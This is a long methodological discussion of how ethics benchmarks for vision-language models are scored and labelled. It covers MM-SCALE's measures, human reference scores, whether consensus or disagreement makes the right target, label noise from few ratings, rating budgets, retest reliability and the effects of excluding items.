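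Pairing one picture with several acts is a good design because a model can't succeed by relying on how grim the picture looks. It has to distinguish returning a stolen wallet from hiding it when both acts are paired with the same street scene.

Scoring models against the mean human rating rewards safe answers. In MM-SCALE, 58% of the human means round to 4 or 5, and 4 is the most common. If the test items resemble the whole dataset, a program that ignored both the picture and the act and answered 4 every time would miss the human mean by about one point on average. It would then beat all six models that Park and colleagues tested, which missed by between 1.2 and 1.6 points, depending on the model and the prompt.

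By contrast, every model looked excellent on the ranking measure NDCG@5 (normalised discounted cumulative gain over the top five positions), scoring about 0.94. This measure sorts scenarios by the model's ratings, takes the human ratings of the top five, divides each by a number that grows with its position (1 for first place, about 1.58 for second, 2 for third), and adds the results. It then divides this total by the total for the best possible order, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

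A bad ranking can score nearly as much as a correct one. Suppose human raters give two acts mean ratings of 4 and 3. The right order gives 4 + 3/1.58, or about 5.89, and the wrong order gives 3 + 4/1.58, or about 5.52. A model that gets the only comparison wrong therefore scores 5.52/5.89, or about 0.94. Under a common variant of the formula that gives extra weight to high ratings, the reversed pair still scores 0.85.

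The pairwise comparison of acts under the same image is more informative. A tie earned half a point, so the program that always answers 4 would score 50%. The models scored only 53% to 62%. Asking them to reason before answering did not reliably help, and it made their ratings bunch together, which produced more ties. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of answers on its two most common ratings rose from 67% to 83%.

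### What a held-out person scores

A score of 62% would be respectable if people managed only 65%, so Park and colleagues computed a human reference score. For each pair of acts, they held out one rater, ranked the acts' acceptability by the other two raters' mean scores, and checked whether the held-out rater ranked them the same way. They repeated this for each rater. The held-out raters agreed with the other two raters' ranking 71.8% of the time (95% confidence interval: 70.9% to 72.7%).

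The people and the models did not have quite the same target. Suppose three raters give act A scores of 5, 4 and 2, and act B scores of 2, 2 and 4. The means are 3.67 and 2.67, so a model that rates A higher earns a full point. The human scores come out differently:

| Held-out rater | Held-out rater prefers | Mean of the other two (A, B) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 3.0, 3.0 | 0.5 (tie) |
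| Second | A | 3.5, 3.0 | 1 |
| Third | B | 4.5, 2.0 | 0 |

The raters average 50% on a pair where the model gets 100%. The human score is lowered because each held-out rater is scored against two ratings, which make a noisier target than the three used for the model. But the score is raised if pairs enter the test because the means of all three ratings differ by at least a point, since the held-out rater has then helped to select the pair and is more likely to agree with the others. Scoring the models against the same two-rater targets, on pairs selected without the held-out rater, would remove both problems.

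These differences probably don't account for the whole gap. The best configuration of any model scored 61.5%, with a confidence interval reaching only 67.2%, and the models still scored lower than people when Park and colleagues dropped the most disputed scenarios.

A model can exceed even a well-matched human reference score. If 60% of people call an act wrong, a randomly chosen person matches the majority 60% of the time, while a model that always gives the majority view matches it every time. The model's higher score would not require any ethical knowledge that people lack.

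Lourie and colleagues estimated how large this effect can be, using 32,000 anecdotes they collected from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and others vote on who was in the wrong. They treated the votes on each anecdote as a sample from an unknown split of opinion, and used the whole dataset to estimate which splits were likely. They then calculated the expected score of an imaginary classifier that always picks the most popular label in each anecdote's true split.

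Their measure was macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1, balances missed cases against false alarms, and gives each label equal weight. On the anecdotes, the imaginary classifier scored 0.707 and people scored 0.490. On an easier task, choosing the less ethical of two short actions, the scores were 0.846 and 0.804. A human score is therefore a sensible target where people mostly agree, but too low where they are divided. A model that scored 0.6 on the anecdotes would beat the human score and still be well short of what is possible.

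### Whether consensus is evidence of what is ethical

A researcher who scores models against the majority answer treats the minority's ratings as mistakes. This makes sense if consensus is the best available evidence of what is ethical, and there is a good case for that. People test moral theories against cases they are already confident about. For example, they would count it against a theory if it permitted locking a dog in a hot car. If such confident judgements are the data of ethics, a large pool of them is better than one researcher's opinions, because individual errors and quirks tend to cancel out. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of five raters is right 68% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98%.

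*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) defends this approach for Delphi, a program trained on crowd workers' judgements of short written situations. In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Talat, Blix and colleagues compare the method with a contest, reported in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was very close. They call it a category error to treat morality the same way, since a moral question, unlike the weight of an ox, has no answer that anyone can check.

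Their more damaging point is that raters can share the same error. They consider discrimination against Roma people unethical even in the parts of Europe where most people are hostile to Roma. The calculation with 101 raters fails in those places, as it would in the left-handed child's town, because the raters' mistakes are not independent.

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* concedes that crowd workers can share prejudices. It proposes a remedy from the philosopher John Rawls, who came to think that general principles should guide and correct particular judgements. This is sensible, but an evaluator who uses such principles to overrule the raters no longer treats their consensus as the final standard.

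An evaluator who relies on consensus should report accuracy against the majority label, the size of the majorities, and who the raters were. Items with large majorities should also be scored separately, because a new group of raters is less likely to reverse their labels. If 60% of the public call the train photograph wrong, a new group of five raters would have a majority for "okay" almost one time in three, compared with about one time in a thousand for an act that 95% call wrong.

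### Whether disagreement is the thing to reproduce

For some questions, the disagreement itself may be the most important fact. If a country is divided over euthanasia, a dataset that records only "wrong" misrepresents what its people think, and a model that matches the dataset perfectly will repeat the error. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes a growing group of researchers who use disagreement as a source of information, which earlier practice treated as a problem to minimise. Talat and colleagues give another reason to preserve disagreement, which is that societies revise their ethics through dissent, as they did over slavery and homosexuality. Majority labels collected before those changes would have marked the reformers' answers as errors.

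However, a faithful copy of the ratings includes the careless ones. One dataset in Leonardelli and colleagues' competition came from a project that tried to deal with this. Four annotators labelled each item and explained their labels, then judged whether each label and explanation was valid. A label that nobody can defend on a second look is probably a mistake, while two different labels with good explanations reflect a real disagreement.

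Prejudice is harder to remove, because people will defend it. If 40% of raters think a landlord may turn away a Roma family, a model must predict 40% to get a perfect score. That prediction would be a correct forecast of opinion but terrible advice. A forecast also doesn't answer someone who asks whether to help an old lady across the street. The fact that most people would help her is at best a reason to do it.

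Rewarding models for predicting disagreement can also make them worse on easy items. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) studied programs that detect sexism in Arabic comments. Programs trained on the shares of votes matched people better on contested comments but worse on unanimous ones, and they marked more comments as contested than people had. A single average would have hidden much of this difference. An evaluator who uses disagreement as the target should therefore report the distance between distributions separately for contested and unanimous items, along with the number of ratings behind each distribution. If the dataset identifies individual raters, the evaluator can also report how well the model predicts each rater's answers.

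### Whether agreement can show that an answer is ethical

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that agreement among people cannot establish which answer is right. Their main example is the Moral Machine, an online game in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The results describe what people say they would choose. Concluding that a car ought to choose the same way is a fallacy, because what people think does not by itself imply what anyone should do. A model that scores well against such data has matched the average opinion of some group, which is a proxy for what is right.

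LaCroix and Luccioni add that a test of ethics needs correct answers to compare with, and philosophers dispute whether moral questions have any. Researchers who publish an "ethics benchmark" assume that correct answers exist, usually without arguing for it. Even if they are right, no test could cover all the rare situations that a model will encounter. LaCroix and Luccioni therefore want researchers to talk about values instead of ethics, and to state whose values they have measured.

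The argument about "is" and "ought" is sound, but it shows less than its proponents claim. It proves that agreement does not guarantee correctness, but agreement could still be evidence of correctness, since most evidence falls short of a guarantee. Defenders of consensus still face a difficulty, because moral judgements can be compared only with other moral judgements, while other kinds of evidence can be checked against something independent, as a thermometer can be checked against boiling water.

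Those other judgements are still a check, since some are better informed and less biased than others. People who learn that left-handedness does no harm, or who hear from adults whose teachers tied their hands to a desk, tend to stop approving of the practice. A consensus deserves more trust if it persists after people learn such things and includes the people affected.

The argument from rare situations is weaker. It applies equally to tests of medical knowledge, and it shows only that a test is incomplete, not that testing is impossible. Doubts about moral facts don't make evaluation pointless either. Someone who thinks there are no moral facts can still prefer a model that helps old ladies across the street to one that calls them a burden, and can score models by that preference as long as they state it in the report.

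Park and colleagues largely accept this limit by calling MM-SCALE a descriptive benchmark rather than a source of moral truth. Talat and colleagues reject a similar defence of Delphi, arguing that a program that hands out moral judgements is prescribing, whatever its makers intended. This objection works against a program that gives advice, but less well against a benchmark, which can measure agreement without advising anyone. Still, a company that picks the higher-scoring of two models because it is "more ethical" is using the benchmark's description of moral judgements as a prescription.

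An evaluator persuaded by LaCroix and Luccioni would report that a model ordered 58% of pairs the same way as English-speaking crowd workers in the United States and Britain, but would not call the model 58% ethical. To treat that agreement as a measure of ethics, the evaluator would have to argue from the items themselves that the raters' answers are right.

That explanation is easy to give for the dog in the hot car, where nearly everyone agrees and the reason is obvious. For the train photograph, raters are almost evenly split between "wrong" and "okay", so a model should not lose a point for choosing either. It is therefore best to score items with a clear majority against the majority answer, score divided items against the distribution of ratings, and publish the two results separately. If evaluators think a large majority is mistaken, as in the left-handed child's town, they should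 publish their reason and the model's score under both the majority's label and their own.

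## One rating per item or several

Of the 789 items in the dataset of Roger and colleagues, 322 had one rating, 278 had two and 189 had three or more. This was an improvement on the first round, when about two thirds of the 1,108 rated items had only one rating. The team recruited new volunteers partly because they worried that a label based on one rating might reflect that person's bias. How much the extra ratings improved the labels depends on how often each volunteer was right and whether the volunteers made the same mistakes.

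### From ratings to labels

Suppose every item has a right answer, either "ethical" or "unethical", and each volunteer gives it 80% of the time. Suppose also that all items are equally hard and that volunteers make mistakes independently of one another. A label based on one rating is then right 80% of the time.

With two ratings, both volunteers are right 64% of the time, both are wrong 4% of the time, and they disagree 32% of the time. A coin toss would settle half of the disagreements correctly, so the label is again right 80% of the time. The second rating does not make the labels more accurate overall, but it helps identify which ones to trust. Labels the volunteers agree on are right 94% of the time (64 out of 68), compared with 50% for labels settled by a coin toss.

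A third rating does improve the label. All three volunteers are right 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five ratings, the majority is right 94.2% of the time.

If every item with "three or more" ratings had exactly three, about 82% of the labels in Roger and colleagues' dataset would be right, since 600 of the 789 items had only one or two ratings. Roger and colleagues don't say how they broke ties. If two raters disagreed 32% of the time, the tie-breaking rule would have decided the labels of about 89 of the 278 items with two ratings.

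The 80% is an assumption, and the result changes a good deal with it:

| Each rater is right | Label from 1 or 2 ratings | Label from 3 | Label from 5 | Labels in the 789-item mix | Apparent score of a model that is right on 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| 70% | 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| 80% | 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 82.3% | 79.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 91.7% | 87.6% |

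If "unclear" is added as a third label and wrong votes split evenly between the two wrong labels, three ratings give the right label 91.2% of the time, because three-way ties are sometimes broken in favour of the right label. The figure for the whole dataset rises only to 82.7%.

### What wrong labels do to a model's score

The last column of the table shows how a good model would score against these labels. If a model is right on 95% of the items and the labels are right on 82.3%, the model matches the label when both are right (0.95 × 0.823, or 78.2%) and when both are wrong (0.05 × 0.177, or 0.9%). Its measured accuracy is therefore about 79%, and most of its apparent mistakes are mistakes in the labels.

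If L is the share of labels that are right, the general rule for two labels is

apparent score = 0.5 + (true score − 0.5) × (2L − 1)

The same rule applies when people rate the model's answers directly. If 95% of a model's answers were ethical, raters would label about 79% of all its answers "ethical".

Wrong labels also shrink the measured difference between models. With L at 82.3%, every difference falls to about 65% of its true size, so models that are right on 95% and 90% of items score 79.1% and 75.8%. The random variation in the scores stays about the same, so a researcher would need about 2.4 times as many items (1 divided by 0.65 squared) to detect the difference as reliably as with perfect labels.

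In principle, a researcher could apply the rule in reverse to recover the true score, but nobody knows L exactly. An apparent score of 79% implies a true score of 98% if the labels are right 80% of the time, and 91% if they are right 85% of the time.

Random mistakes pull scores towards 50%, which makes an even split hard to interpret. Roger and colleagues were surprised that their first round of labels divided almost equally between "ethical", "unethical" and "unclear". Volunteers pressing the three buttons at random would have produced the same split, so it isn't evidence that the labels are good. However, the real volunteers' agreement on the clearer test items suggests that they weren't pressing at random.

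### Mistakes that raters share

This arithmetic assumes that extra ratings cancel out individual errors. Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) prove in *Minority Reports* that, for yes-or-no labels, adding two raters to an odd-sized panel makes a wrong majority less likely only if each rater is wrong less than half the time. They assume that their workers meet this condition, and their data concern objects in images, such as whether a figure in a street scene is a pedestrian.

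On moral questions, raters may be right more than half the time on average but not on particular items. Suppose volunteers are right 95% of the time on three quarters of the items, but only 35% of the time on the rest, which concern something most of them are prejudiced about. Their average is still 80%, but extra ratings barely improve the labels. Majority labels are right 81.5% of the time with three ratings and 80.8% with five. As the panel grows, the figure approaches 75%, because the majority becomes almost certain to be right on the first group of items and wrong on the second.

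With a very large panel, a model that shared the volunteers' prejudice would then score 100%, while a model that was right about everything would score 75%. Disagreement among the raters would do little to reveal these errors, since a 65% majority for the wrong answer looks the same as a 65% majority for the right one.

### Averaged scores

When raters give scores instead of labels, their average becomes more reliable as the panel grows. Suppose each score is the item's true value plus an independent error. If r is the reliability of one rating, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items, then the reliability of the average of K ratings is

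K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of K ratings. It holds because averaging divides the error variance by K and leaves the differences between items unchanged. Each further rating adds less reliability than the one before. A reliability of 0.5 for one rating becomes 0.67 for two, 0.75 for three, 0.83 for five and 0.91 for ten.

The formula also gives the number of ratings needed to reach a target reliability. In DIVE, the people who judged the harmfulness of generated pictures had an overall reliability of 0.24. If that figure is the reliability of a single rating, reaching 0.8 would require averaging 13 ratings.

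Unreliable averages limit how well a model can appear to do. A model that predicted every item's true value exactly would correlate with the averaged ratings at the square root of their reliability. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.5, that correlation is 0.71 with one rating per item and 0.87 with three.

Park and colleagues report that the three ratings of a scenario in MM-SCALE had an average standard deviation of 0.68 on the five-point scale. The standard error is therefore about 0.39 for the mean of three ratings and about 0.56 for the difference between two such means. To exclude ordinary variation among annotators, they compare two scenarios only if their mean ratings differ by at least one point, which is about 1.8 standard errors of the difference. This rule removes most accidental orderings but not all, because the means of two equally acceptable scenarios would still differ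 by that much about 7% of the time.

The formula counts a prejudice that every rater holds as part of the item's true value, so averaging does nothing to remove it.

### More items or more ratings

A project that can pay for 3,000 ratings could rate 3,000 items once, 1,000 items three times or 120 items 25 times. Researchers write the number of items as N and the number of ratings per item as K, so the budget is N × K ratings. Recent studies disagree about how to divide it.

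For yes-or-no labels, it is better to collect one rating on each of many items than several ratings on each of fewer items. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time, two models are right on 95% and 90% of items, and the models' mistakes are independent. With one rating on each of 3,000 items, the measured difference between the models shrinks from 5 points to 3.0, which is 4.4 times its standard error. With three ratings on each of 1,000 items, the difference shrinks only to 4.0 points, but that is just 3.4 times its standard error. Single ratings produce less accurate labels, but having three times as many items more than makes up for this.

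Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, come closer to the opposite conclusion. They wanted to know how large N and K must be to show that one model is better than another. No existing dataset had enough ratings to test this directly, so they fitted statistical distributions to existing datasets, including one of 107,620 online comments, each rated for toxicity by five people. They used these distributions to simulate human ratings and the responses of two models. Model A responded just as the simulated people did, while model B's responses were slightly distorted, so a good test should find that A is better.

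The first measure scored each model by the distance between its average response and the average human rating. With 1,000 items, the test needed at least 25 ratings per item to find a statistically significant difference (one that would arise less than 5% of the time if the models were equally good). Five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common measures. With a fixed budget, using as many as 100 ratings per item could make the comparison more sensitive.

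The best way to divide the ratings between more items and more ratings per item depended on the measure. One measure counted "wins", the items on which model A's average was closer than model B's to the human average. For wins, more items with fewer ratings per item worked better. If A's error on an item is 0.10 and B's is 0.12, A wins. If new ratings of that item change A's error to 0.11, A still wins, so the added precision doesn't change the count, though it would change a measure based on the size of the errors.

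Measures of opinion need many ratings per item because a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. If the public is evenly divided on an act, the share of raters who call it wrong has a standard error of 22 percentage points with five ratings, 10 points with 25 and 5 points with 100. With five ratings, the measured share could easily be 40% or 80%, so it is hard to tell whether a model that predicts 50% is more accurate than one that predicts 60%.

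The simulation may overstate the practical benefit of a larger K, because each model also gave K responses per item. Raising K therefore averaged out variation in the models' responses as well as in the raters'. A researcher who collects one verdict per item from a model and adds only human ratings should expect a smaller gain.

Homan and colleagues also treated every rating as independent of the ratings on other items. But one person usually rates many items, and a strict person is strict on all of them. Each full batch in Roger and colleagues' study included 40 random items, so one strict volunteer could have decided dozens of labels. If the errors within a batch had a correlation of just 0.05, a researcher could estimate the overall share of ethical answers from its 40 ratings only as precisely as from 14 ratings by 14 different people.

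Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) took account of this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They resampled real ratings instead of generating them from fitted distributions. In one of their datasets, the same 123 people rated the safety of all 350 chatbot conversations. Another is the set of toxicity comments, which people had rated in batches of 20. The researchers compared a method that draws raters separately for each item with methods that keep a rater's answers to different items together.

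Keeping them together raised the number of ratings needed. In a test that randomly altered 30% of the worse model's responses, the best K for average error rose from 40 to 100 on the conversations and from 9 to 20 on the comments. Each value is the best K at the smallest budget that gave a significant result.

The results differed for accuracy against the most common label. On the comments, the best K was 1 under both methods, though the budget needed for a significant result rose from 500 ratings to 2,500. On the conversations, the best K was 40, so the best division of the budget can vary between datasets even with the same measure.

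Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, found that spreading ratings out worked better. They studied conversations in which three people had labelled the emotion in each line. Their program was given some of the votes on one line and forecast how all three people would vote on the next. They compared giving every line about the same number of votes with giving some lines all three votes and the others none. Across three datasets and five budgets, the even spread gave better forecasts in all 15 cases, and the difference was clear in 14.

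They also measured how much each extra vote on an item helped a program predict the label a held-out rater chose. The second vote helped on every dataset, but less than the first. On one dataset, seeing one other rater's vote raised the probability the program gave to the right label by about 79% (as a geometric average), and seeing a second raised it by a further 25%. On the dataset with the smallest gains, the increases were about 20% and 7%.

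These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies had different aims. Wen and colleagues had to make a forecast for every line, so the forecast for a line without votes was a guess. Homan and colleagues were choosing items for a test, where an unrated item can be left out without harm. They also measured small differences between averages, which can be detected only if each average is precise. Neither study used moral judgements of images, so their exact values of K shouldn't be carried over to an ethics test, but the reasons behind them should hold.

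An evaluator who wants to know which model more often matches the majority on fairly clear cases should collect a few ratings on each of many items. Testing whether a model reproduces the division of opinion on euthanasia takes dozens of ratings per item, so the evaluator will have to use fewer items.

If every item is rated only once, nobody can tell how noisy the labels are, either. A mixed design, in which only some items get several ratings, avoids this. Roger and colleagues' 789 items had at least 1,445 ratings between them. The same number would have been enough to give 82 randomly chosen items nine ratings each and every other item one. The 82 items would show how often volunteers disagree, which a researcher could use to judge how far to trust the single ratings.

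### Deciding item by item

A project doesn't have to fix K in advance. The simplest adaptive rule is to collect two ratings and ask for a third only if they differ. With two possible labels, this always gives the same result as a majority of three, because a third rater can't overturn two who agree. If raters are right 80% of the time, they differ on 32% of items, so the project needs 2.32 ratings per item on average instead of 3. For 789 items, that is about 1,830 ratings instead of 2,367.

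Collecting more ratings only when the first two raters disagree saves money but understates disagreement. If 60% of the public think an act is wrong and 40% think it is okay, the first two raters will agree 52% of the time, and in those cases the dataset will record the item as unanimous. A researcher who wants the distribution of opinion, or who plans to score contested items separately, should collect a fixed number of ratings for a random sample of items.

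More elaborate methods try to predict where another rating will help. Wen and colleagues trained a program to estimate the value of each further rating from information available before anyone had rated the line, and gave each rating to the line where its estimated value was highest. This beat an even spread at all five budgets on two of their datasets. It didn't help on the third, and was clearly worse there at a budget of one rating per line. The information available for that dataset was almost no use for predicting which lines needed more ratings, so the program was fitting noise. Simpler rules that sent ratings to the lines with the most uncertain forecasts gave no consistent advantage either. Wen and colleagues recommend testing such a method on data set aside for the purpose before relying on it.

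Liao and colleagues reduce the number of ratings with a method that would be dangerous for moral labels. Their program predicts which planned ratings will disagree with the eventual majority and cancels them. On their street images, this removed over 35% of the repeated ratings and preserved more than 99.9% of the majority labels. The workers' skill, the ambiguity of the image and fatigue during a shift helped to predict disagreement. Little is lost by dropping a tired worker's opinion about whether something is a pedestrian. On an ethics test, however, the same program could learn that a certain rater usually objects to photographs of animal experiments and cancel her ratings of them. The majority labels would stay the same, but the dataset would not show that anyone disagreed.

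### The same rater, asked twice

A second person's rating of an item shows whether others share the first person's view. To find out whether the first person has a settled view at all, researchers have to ask her again.

Retesting each rater and comparing different raters can together separate careless mistakes from real differences of opinion. Suppose every rater has a firm opinion on each item but presses the wrong one of two buttons 10% of the time. Each rater would then repeat her own label on 82% of items. If everybody held the same opinions, two raters would also match on 82% of items. If they match on only 60%, the average pair must hold different opinions on about a third of the items. Without the retest, a researcher couldn't tell this situation from one in which everyone agrees but the buttons are badly labelled.

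A second rating from the same person can't replace a rating from someone else, because averaging one person's two answers would reduce the effect of slips but not of biases.

Roger and colleagues could easily have included a retest, because every batch contained the same ten test items. A volunteer who asked for a second batch a week later would have judged all ten again. The team used Discord user IDs to stop anyone from voting twice on a label. Recording repeat answers separately would have kept that protection and measured how consistently volunteers judged the same items.

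Psychologists have rarely tested whether people give the same moral judgements when asked again. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* found only one earlier study that had addressed this directly. It reports that in this earlier study, Helzer and colleagues asked people whether five actions were morally appropriate. Each action sacrificed something valuable to save something else, such as diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. At least eight days later, some of the same people answered again. The correlation between their average answers on the two occasions was 0.66, which Helzer and colleagues described as highly consistent.

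The correlation of 0.66 is between averages of five answers, so it is weaker evidence about single answers, which are what an image dataset contains. A person who switched from "yes" to "no" on one dilemma and from "no" to "yes" on another would have the same average both times. If people differed only in how permissive they are in general, and their answers otherwise varied by chance, the correlation for a single answer would be only about 0.28. If people instead had separate and firm opinions on each dilemma, it could be as high as 0.66. Where "yes" and "no" are equally common, people would repeat 64% of their answers at the lower correlation and 83% at the higher one.

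Questionnaires about moral attitudes give similar or somewhat higher figures. *Moral expansiveness short form* tested a scale of how widely people extend moral concern, and found a correlation of 0.61 between 307 people's scores and their scores five weeks later. *Moralized Rationality* tested a scale of how far people treat reliance on logic and evidence as a moral matter, and found a correlation of 0.77, which was about the same after two months as after four. Both figures are for total scores over several questions, so they too probably overstate how consistently people answer a single question.

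None of these studies used photographs or gave people six seconds to decide. A trolley dilemma is also unusually hard, and people are presumably more consistent about a dog locked in a hot car. The results are still a reason to doubt that a volunteer who quickly rated an image once would always give it the same rating a week later.

MM-SCALE includes a step that resembles a retest. While people rated the scenarios, a vision-language model also predicted a rating for each one. If the prediction differed from a person's rating by at least one point, the interface prompted the person to confirm the rating. Park and colleagues report that this happened for 5,284 of the 21,977 scenarios (24%), and that people changed their rating in 366 of those cases (6.9%).

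The 93% figure is not a sound measure of the raters' consistency. They confirmed their ratings while the first answer was still fresh, so they could repeat it from memory without judging the scene again. Being asked to confirm can also influence the answer, since some people will take it as a hint that they were wrong and others will defend what they said. Raters were asked to reconsider only the ratings that the model disagreed with, so they were never asked to recheck a mistake that the model shared.

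This last problem could make the labels more like the model's judgements, because people could correct their answers where they disagreed with the model but not where they agreed with it. The effect can't be large, as fewer than 2% of the scenarios were affected by the changes. Park and colleagues also found that leaving out the reconfirmed scenarios changed NDCG@5 by less than 0.01, but this is only weak reassurance, because good and bad models get similar scores on that measure.

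A proper retest would choose the items at random, hide the first answers and wait at least a week. If the interface also asked people to confirm a random sample of the ratings the model agreed with, researchers could compare how often people changed their minds when the model agreed and when it disagreed, and estimate how much its disagreement had prompted the changes.

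## Items, ratings and answers that are left out

Researchers rarely calculate an ethics score from everything they collected. They may leave out items that nobody rated, items that raters found unclear, items on which raters disagreed, ratings that look careless or malicious, and model responses with no usable answer. Each exclusion can change the score, so two teams with the same ratings can publish different results.

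### How 2,844 items became 789

Roger and colleagues lost items at three stages:

| Stage | Items left | Items lost |
|---|---|---|
| Every image paired with every prompt | 3,052 | |
| MAGMA's answer contains Latin letters | 2,844 | 208 |
| Volunteers rated the item in the first 50 sessions | 1,108 | 1,736 |
| The leading label is not "unclear" | 789 | 319 |

The 1,736 unrated items are the largest loss but the least worrying, because the bot picked the 40 items in each batch at random and the volunteers' opinions had no influence on which items they rated. If the draws were random, the share of each label among the 1,108 rated items should be within about two percentage points of its share among all 2,844. Unrated items cause more trouble when people choose what to rate. Volunteers would often skip a picture of a shooting if they could, which would raise or lower the score depending on how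 the model handles shootings.

The 319 unclear items are different because they were removed based on the volunteers' opinions. Of the 789 items that remained, 369 (47%) were labelled "ethical", but those 369 make up only 33% of all 1,108 rated items. The exclusion also raised the share of "unethical" items from 35% to 49%, so it makes the model look better or worse depending on which label a researcher reports.

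Most of these items had only one rating at that stage, so one unsure volunteer was often enough to remove an item. The second group of volunteers couldn't correct this, because they saw only the 789 items that were kept. After their ratings, 34 of the 789 had become "unclear". Some of the 319 removed items would presumably have become clear if anyone had rated them again.

The cutoff that Roger and colleagues proposed, between 10% and 25% "unclear" votes, has a similar weakness. On an item with three ratings, one such vote is 33%, which is enough to exceed the cutoff. If each volunteer pressed "unclear" by accident 10% of the time, the rule would remove 10% of items with one rating and 27% of items with three, even if both groups were equally clear. A percentage cutoff therefore needs a minimum number of ratings per item.

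### Worst-case bounds

Nobody knows how many of the 319 items would have been labelled "ethical" after more ratings. The share of ethical items among the 1,108 is 369/1,108, or 33%, if none of them would have been, and (369 + 319)/1,108, or 62%, if all of them would have been. These two figures are the *worst-case bounds* on that share.

The method works for any exclusion. If a researcher keeps n of N items, and a share s of the kept items has the label of interest, then

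lowest possible share = s × n/N

highest possible share = s × n/N + (N − n)/N

The distance between the bounds equals the proportion of items left out, here 29 percentage points. More ratings of the 789 kept items would make their labels more accurate but would not bring the bounds closer together. The bounds also assume that those labels are correct, so errors in them add further uncertainty.

Statisticians call this approach *partial identification*. It is attractive because it needs no extra assumptions about the missing data. *Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification* (2023) applies it to a harder case, in which researchers have no true labels and calculate the best and worst performance consistent with the available data.

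However, the bounds can be too wide to use. For all 2,844 items, they run from 13% to 85%. A more sensible approach is to rely on random selection for the 1,736 unrated items, where there is good reason to trust it, and keep the worst case only for the 319 that lack such a reason.

A small follow-up could narrow the range from 29 percentage points to about six. Suppose new volunteers carefully rated 60 of the 319 items, chosen at random, and labelled 30% of them "ethical". The estimate for all 1,108 items would then be about 42%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 39% to 45%.

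Worst-case bounds are even wider for comparisons between models. If one model beats another by 45 items out of 900, and another 100 items are missing, its full result could be anything from 55 items behind to 145 ahead. It would fall 55 behind only if it were wrong and the second model right on every missing item, which is unlikely. But if the missing items all concern one topic, such as euthanasia, the second model could do much better on them.

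### Items on which raters disagree

Leaving out contested items usually raises a model's accuracy, because a narrow majority is harder to match, but in NormLens it lowered the scores. Han and colleagues left out 230 situations, about 10% of the total, because raters had chosen all three labels ("wrong", "okay" and "impossible"). Any label that a rater chose counts as correct in NormLens, so no model could have failed on these situations. If GPT-4's 85.9% on the two-label situations had been a simple proportion, adding 230 correct answers would have raised it to 88.4%. Han and colleagues still released the 230 situations.

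They also removed individual ratings, aiming to exclude explanations that make no sense, such as approving of reading while driving because reading is always great. One worker read each judgement with its explanation and clicked "I agree" or "I don't agree", and only ratings marked "I agree" were kept. On average, 4.59 of the five ratings were kept for each unanimous situation and 4.51 for each two-label one, so the workers rejected about 900 ratings, or 9%.

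However, a worker who held a different moral view could also click "I don't agree". If four raters say "wrong" and one says "okay", rejecting the "okay" makes a split situation unanimous. Workers rejected moral judgements more often than physical ones. They rejected 14% of the ratings in situations that ended up unanimously "wrong", but only 5% in those that ended up unanimously "impossible". There were too few rejections to explain most of the unanimity, but a second reviewer for each rejected rating would have been a useful safeguard.

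#### MORALISE

Lin and colleagues, who presented MORALISE at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, were much stricter. Their annotators, all graduate students in fields related to machine learning, collected images from sites such as Pinterest and Reddit and removed any that looked AI-generated. For each of the 13 moral topics, they gathered at least 50 image-text pairs in which the text conveys the violation and 50 in which the image does. They looked for at least five settings per topic. Scenes about care, for example, are set in schools, hospitals, refugee shelters, nursing homes and workplaces.

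The annotators then voted on which topics each pair belonged to and discarded low-quality examples. Pairs with less than 83% agreement went to two senior experts, and the team discarded any pair the experts could not agree on. Lin and colleagues don't say how many pairs they discarded to reach the final 2,481, so nobody can calculate worst-case bounds.

An agreement threshold removes divisive items much more often than clear ones. Suppose five of six annotators must agree. An act that 95% of people consider wrong would pass 97% of the time, while an act that 60% consider wrong would pass 27% of the time. About one in seven of the divisive acts that passed would carry the minority's label, and the dataset would not mark them as contested.

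This selection suits a benchmark of widely shared norms, which Lin and colleagues set out to build. A model's score therefore measures its performance on clear cases, and is little evidence of how it handles cases that divide people. The threshold can also remove items that show obvious wrongdoing. For example, annotators might all condemn a boss who promotes his nephew but disagree about whether he violated fairness, justice or responsibility.

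#### MM-SCALE

Park and colleagues kept scenarios regardless of how much the acceptability ratings varied. They excluded a scenario from a task only when they could not define a right answer. This happened in the task that tests a model's use of evidence, when the three raters gave three different answers on whether the text, the image or both had decided their judgement, leaving no majority. They kept these scenarios in the tasks that use the acceptability ratings, which still have a mean.

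This is a good rule because it applies the exclusion only to the task that requires it. Park and colleagues then tested how much a stricter rule would have changed the results. They recalculated the comparison between pairs of acts under the same image, leaving out the scenarios on which raters disagreed most. "SD" is the standard deviation of a scenario's three ratings.

| Scenarios left out | Human reference score | Range of model scores | Human lead over the best model |
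|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.718 | 0.530–0.620 | 0.098 |
| SD above 1.0 | 0.799 | 0.583–0.664 | 0.135 |
| The 10% with the highest SD | 0.747 | 0.562–0.603 | 0.144 |
| The 20% with the highest SD | 0.779 | 0.579–0.658 | 0.121 |
| Ratings of both 1 and 5 | 0.738 | 0.542–0.581 | 0.157 |

Every filter raised the human score, by up to eight points. The models gained less, and the best model score fell under two of the filters. Park and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters can't explain why the models did worse than people.

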